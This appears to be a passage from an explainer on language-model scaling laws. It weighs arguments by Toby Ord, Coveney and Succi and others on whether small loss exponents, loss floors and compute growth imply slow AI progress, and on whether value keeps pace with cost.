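−ln Q = K/k^r

where Q is now the pass@k rate. More training compute lowers K and raises r, so extra attempts help a well-trained model more. They fitted the law to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using up to 32 attempts and models with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP. For larger models and more attempts, its average error was 2.8 percentage points.

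A power law falls more slowly than one might expect from a single problem. If the model solves that problem with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which decays exponentially with k. The average over many problems of varying difficulty can still follow a power law, as the average over rare and common items does in Hutter's theory. Krajewski and colleagues leave open whether variation in difficulty causes the power law.

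Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, as a set of tests can for code. In Sinha and colleagues' sums, taking the most common answer from several attempts brought only slight gains, while longer reasoning within one attempt raised the number of steps from a handful to hundreds or thousands. The pass@k curve therefore can't predict the returns to longer reasoning.

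## Do small exponents mean slow progress?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known argument that scaling laws are disappointing in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on Forethought's website. It starts from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.050. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Turning the law around then gives

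compute = constant × accuracy^20

By the same calculation, the amount of data must grow as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' graphs, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it takes grow as a power of its size, but they rarely mean powers above 3. Ord concludes that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling".

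He doesn't think better algorithms solve the problem, because in his account they cut the compute needed to about a third each year but leave the exponent unchanged. (The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which seems to have raised the exponent, is an exception.) He also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry if each further improvement took another 70-fold increase.

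### The comparison with computer simulation

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) treats the loss like the error of a computer simulation. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already consider slow. Coveney and Succi give language models an exponent of 0.1, slightly above Kaplan and colleagues' values, so a tenfold cut takes 10 billion times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times the compute. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) makes the same argument using the 1,024 times the resources needed to halve the loss, which it calls unsustainable.

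Coveney and Succi object to the absolute cost of progress. Their example is GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o but brought little improvement in math and science. They accept that nobody has met a wall in their strict sense, a negative exponent, which would mean that more resources make models worse. They even find an exponent of 0.1 impressive for such a hard problem. A standard grid method would do worse in anything above 20 dimensions, and a passage of 100 words has far more than that.

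They attribute the low exponents to extreme fluctuations inside the networks and to chance correlations, which multiply as a dataset grows. They argue this largely by analogy with other complex systems, and the theories covered earlier derive small exponents without either cause.

### Subtracting the floor

One reply is that an exponent of 0.05 or 0.1 describes the whole loss, including its irreducible floor. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that an exponent of 0.07 published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 has the same problem.

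Succi, Coveney and Hansen answer a different paper, the study of overlapping features by Liu and colleagues. They describe it as arguing that ignoring a "pedestal", their word for the floor, biases the low exponents. The study is mainly about why the loss falls with width, but Liu and colleagues do fit a floor. They find a width exponent of 0.91 across four families of models and compare it with the refitted Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.35. But they also suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because making models wider is inefficient.

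The 2026 answer accepts the floor and argues that it makes no practical difference. With the loss scaled to 1 at N = 1, and p as the floor on that scale,

L = p + (1 − p)/N^α

When N is small, the second term dominates and the loss falls with exponent α, which Succi and colleagues take to be 1/3. When N is large, the floor dominates and the curve flattens. The two terms are equal at

N = ((1 − p)/p)^3

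For p = 0.01, that is about a million. Succi and colleagues judge that p is well above 0.01 for language models, so the exponent of 1/3 would be irrelevant at any modern scale.

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and unlimited data, A/N^α equals the floor at about 10 million parameters. This corresponds to a p of only 0.004, lower than Succi and colleagues assume, but models in practical use have far more than 10 million parameters, so Succi and colleagues are right that the total loss flattens. On the compute-optimal path in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the local slope of the total loss is 0.038 at 10^21 FLOP, 0.019 at 10^23 and 0.009 at 10^25, all lower than the 0.05 that Ord found so poor. Czech and colleagues note that with enough compute, every sensible split between parameters and data gives almost the same loss, so a scaling law no longer helps to choose between them.

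A small exponent does not imply that a model is learning badly. Suppose a text is a record of fair coin tosses. The best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It has nothing left to learn, so more data and parameters cannot lower its loss, and the slope of its total loss is zero. By Succi and colleagues' standard, that is the worst possible exponent.

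They also argue that numerical analysts expect the error of a sound method to vanish with unlimited resources. In language modeling, the reducible loss, or the loss above a floor, should vanish. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the loss of the best possible predictor given the same input. It divides the floor into a part that extra context could remove and a subjective part that nothing can. If a task requires a loss below the subjective part, the paper advises redefining the task.

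The slope of the reducible loss is therefore the better measure of learning, while the slope of the total loss shows how much the average prediction still changes. However, the fitted floor may include limits of current architectures as well as the unpredictability of text. Coveney and Succi care most about scientific questions with one right answer, for which the floor should be close to zero. An exponent measured on web text doesn't establish how fast errors on such questions fall, whether or not the fit includes a floor.

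### One-third for data, one-sixth for compute

The reply also needs correcting because the exponent of 1/3 is for data or parameters alone. Ord's 0.05 should be compared with the matching compute exponent, which is 1/6.

| Quantity | Exponent | Resources for a halving | Resources for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a Monte Carlo simulation | 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Reducible loss, data or parameters alone | 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
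| Reducible loss, compute | 1/6 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| Total loss, Coveney and Succi's exponent | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Total loss, compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Subtracting the floor makes a tenfold cut in loss possible, but it still requires increasing compute by a factor 10,000 times as large as a tenfold cut in Monte Carlo error does. Even this comparison understates how much compute language models need to become more accurate, because the reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of the errors in their probabilities. Halving those errors means cutting the reducible loss to a quarter, which takes about 4,000 times the compute.

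The floor explains only part of the gap between 0.05 and 1/6. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured a floor of 1.7 nats. Subtracting it from the loss at both ends of the graph Ord uses leaves a reducible loss that falls from 4.3 to 1.3 over a million-fold increase in compute. That is an exponent of about 0.09, which means that halving the reducible loss takes about 3,000 times as much compute. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments.

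The exponent could still improve. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derives a data exponent of 0.5 for language and concludes that models may be able to use data somewhat more efficiently. With α at 0.35, that exponent would raise γ to about 0.21 and lower the halving factor to 29.

Succi and colleagues use the 4/d theory to argue that any dataset with more than 40 intrinsic dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, and lower still if the data is rough, like the velocity of a turbulent fluid. But they also call 4/d a lower bound, so the exponent could be above 0.1. The theory also describes an error that vanishes in the limit, so its exponent should be compared with the measured α for the reducible loss, which is about 0.35.

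### The choice of scale

Ord's 20th power depends on defining accuracy as 1/loss. This scale has a maximum because the loss can't fall below E. With the refitted value of 1.82 for E, the maximum is 0.55, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP already scores 0.52. That is 95 percent of the maximum, but saying that language models are 95 percent of the way to perfection would be as misleading as citing the 20th power.

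The table describes three models on the compute-optimal path of the refitted Chinchilla law. The test is the imaginary one from the previous section. Time horizons are given relative to the first model's and are assumed to grow as C^0.62, the rough estimate from that section.

| Measure | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.31 | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| Ord's accuracy (1/loss) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
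| Reducible loss | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Score on the imaginary test | 0.2% | 35% | 85% |
| Relative time horizon | 1 | 17 | 300 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy, which Ord measures as 1/loss, by 13 percent, and the second raises it by 6 percent. Each increase also cuts the reducible loss by more than half and multiplies the length of tasks the model can complete by 17. All of these measures are valid, but only some track what people want from a model, and there is no special reason to expect 1/loss to be one of them. Small gains can also compound over long tasks.

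The choice of scale also affects how one describes past progress. Each GPT generation used seventy times the compute of the one before, which is roughly what it takes to halve the reducible loss. Ord sees this as a large increase in compute for one visible improvement. On the other scale, each generation would have removed half of what was left to learn, if the models had been compute-optimal.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Ord said that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is correct for the total loss, as long as the loss is far above its floor. If "remaining error" means only the part that training can still remove, halving it takes 49 or 90 times as much compute, depending on which of the two main Chinchilla fits is used. In his essay, Ord also interprets a bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve of loss against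 compute, plotted on logarithmic axes, as a sign of even worse scaling, but a floor produces this kind of bend too.

In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord has since discussed how an AI agent's time horizon depends on the compute spent while it works, where the returns look very different. At low budgets, the horizon seems to grow as at least the fifth power of compute, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by at least 32. At higher budgets, the returns become poor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, cautions in a reply that these curves come from cutting agents off early. An agent that knew its budget was small might do better with it, so the early part of the curve may be too steep.

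### Cost per gain and gain per year

Ord's 20th power, Coveney and Succi's 1,024 and the corrected figure of 64 all describe the resources needed for a gain. None of them involves time, so none is a rate of progress. Ord himself writes that progress can be impressive as a function of time even if it isn't as a function of resources.

When effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year. At the recent rates of G = 5 and h = 3, with γ = 1/6, it falls by 36 percent a year, or 24 percent without better methods. A small exponent lowers this percentage but doesn't make it shrink over time.

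Coveney and Succi use the same mathematics, with an exponent of 0.1, to estimate that if data doubled every year, information would double only every ten years. They apply the same ten-year figure to chips whose power doubles every year. Information would still grow exponentially, at 7 percent a year, and the slow pace comes as much from the assumed annual doubling as from the exponent. With the same exponent, information would double every 4.3 years if compute grew fivefold a year, and every 2.6 years if effective compute grew 15-fold a year.

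A constant percentage reduction, however, removes less loss each year. For a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the budget of the largest known run, the two Chinchilla fits give a reducible loss of 0.05 and 0.08 nats. Another year of compute growth at the recent rate would remove about 0.02 or 0.03 nats, or between 1 and 1.5 percent of the total loss. How much that matters depends on what a model must learn to remove the remaining loss. Chinchilla's loss was 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7 points higher on MMLU.

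At recent rates, halving the reducible loss takes about a year and a half. Spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, so each halving costs roughly seven times as much as the last. This factor is much less than 64 because cheaper chips and better methods make up the difference, but steady progress still requires steeply rising budgets.

*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on gwern.net, argues that returns under a power law have always diminished, so "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known law predicts. So far, the loss has not been worse than forecast. Meanwhile, models' abilities have grown quickly. In July 2025, Coveney and Succi concluded that making language models reliable enough for science was "intractable by any reasonable measure", and thought it very unlikely that agents built from them would do better. Within 16 months, METR had found models that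 could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Much of that progress came from post-training and longer reasoning, which pretraining exponents don't cover.

### What has to keep multiplying

The steady percentage lasts only as long as inputs or efficiency keep growing by a constant factor. In the case of a constant physical budget that Lu works out, if efficiency doubles r times a year, the share of the reducible loss left after t years is

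(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2))^(−γ)

If efficiency never improves, this becomes (1 + t)^(−γ). The table uses γ = 1/6 and an efficiency doubling every 16 months, the historical rate Lu cites for image recognition.

| Efficiency | Fall in reducible loss, first ten years | Fall over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 16 months | 62% | 58% |
| Never improves | 33% | 10% |

If training resources keep doubling, the second decade brings nearly as much progress as the first. Without repeated doublings, progress soon slows, and a small exponent does mean slow progress.

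Actual conditions will probably lie between the recent boom and Lu's flat budget. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, considers the case where investment stops growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. With γ = 1/6, halving the reducible loss would then take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast without growing budgets, which is uncertain if many of their gains depend on scale.

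The amount of training data has to multiply too. Liu and Gore are relatively unconcerned about this, because in their theory the loss falls with the number of training steps, and unique text matters only until there is enough of good quality and variety. Developers could then reuse text instead of finding more. But in experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, large models overfitted after a few passes, which suggests that there is a limit to how much reuse can help.

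Ord's forecast is more moderate than one might expect from the 20th power. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett and Ord, he says that exponential growth in inputs can't continue forever and that the boost to AI progress from added compute will roughly halve. He expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward, not in 2026. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining will keep holding, and allows that new ways of using compute may replace those that run out. His forecast is about gain per year, and it rests more on limits to spending, text and chips than on the exponent.

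### Whether value grows as fast as cost

Companies will keep multiplying their inputs only if the results are worth the money. In *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), argues that they are. He accepts that a model's intelligence grows only as the logarithm of the resources spent on it, but says the value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential".

The two claims are compatible. If intelligence is the logarithm of compute, ln C, and each unit of it multiplies value by e^k, then value grows as C^k. Returns on investment increase with scale when k is above 1 and diminish when it is below 1, though the total value may still justify the cost. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, it will eventually outgrow C^k for any fixed k. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord suggests that financial returns could scale well even if technical measures don't,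 and that returns growing faster than investment would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

There is little direct evidence on k. OpenAI has published two graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year, which would make k almost exactly 1 if the compute caused the revenue. Ord doubts that it did. He thinks it would be a fluke for k to stay so close to 1 in such a messy relationship while the company moved from pretraining to other uses of compute. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and he doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

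In the same discussion, Ben West considers what METR's time horizons would imply if an hour of human work always had the same value. A model that can do tasks twice as long would then be worth twice as much. By the rough estimate that horizons grow as C^0.62, doubling the horizon takes three times the compute, so k would be 0.62 and value would grow more slowly than cost. West finds the assumption implausibly simple. For example, it leaves out that a developer pays for training once and can then sell the model's work many times, but pays for longer reasoning on every question.
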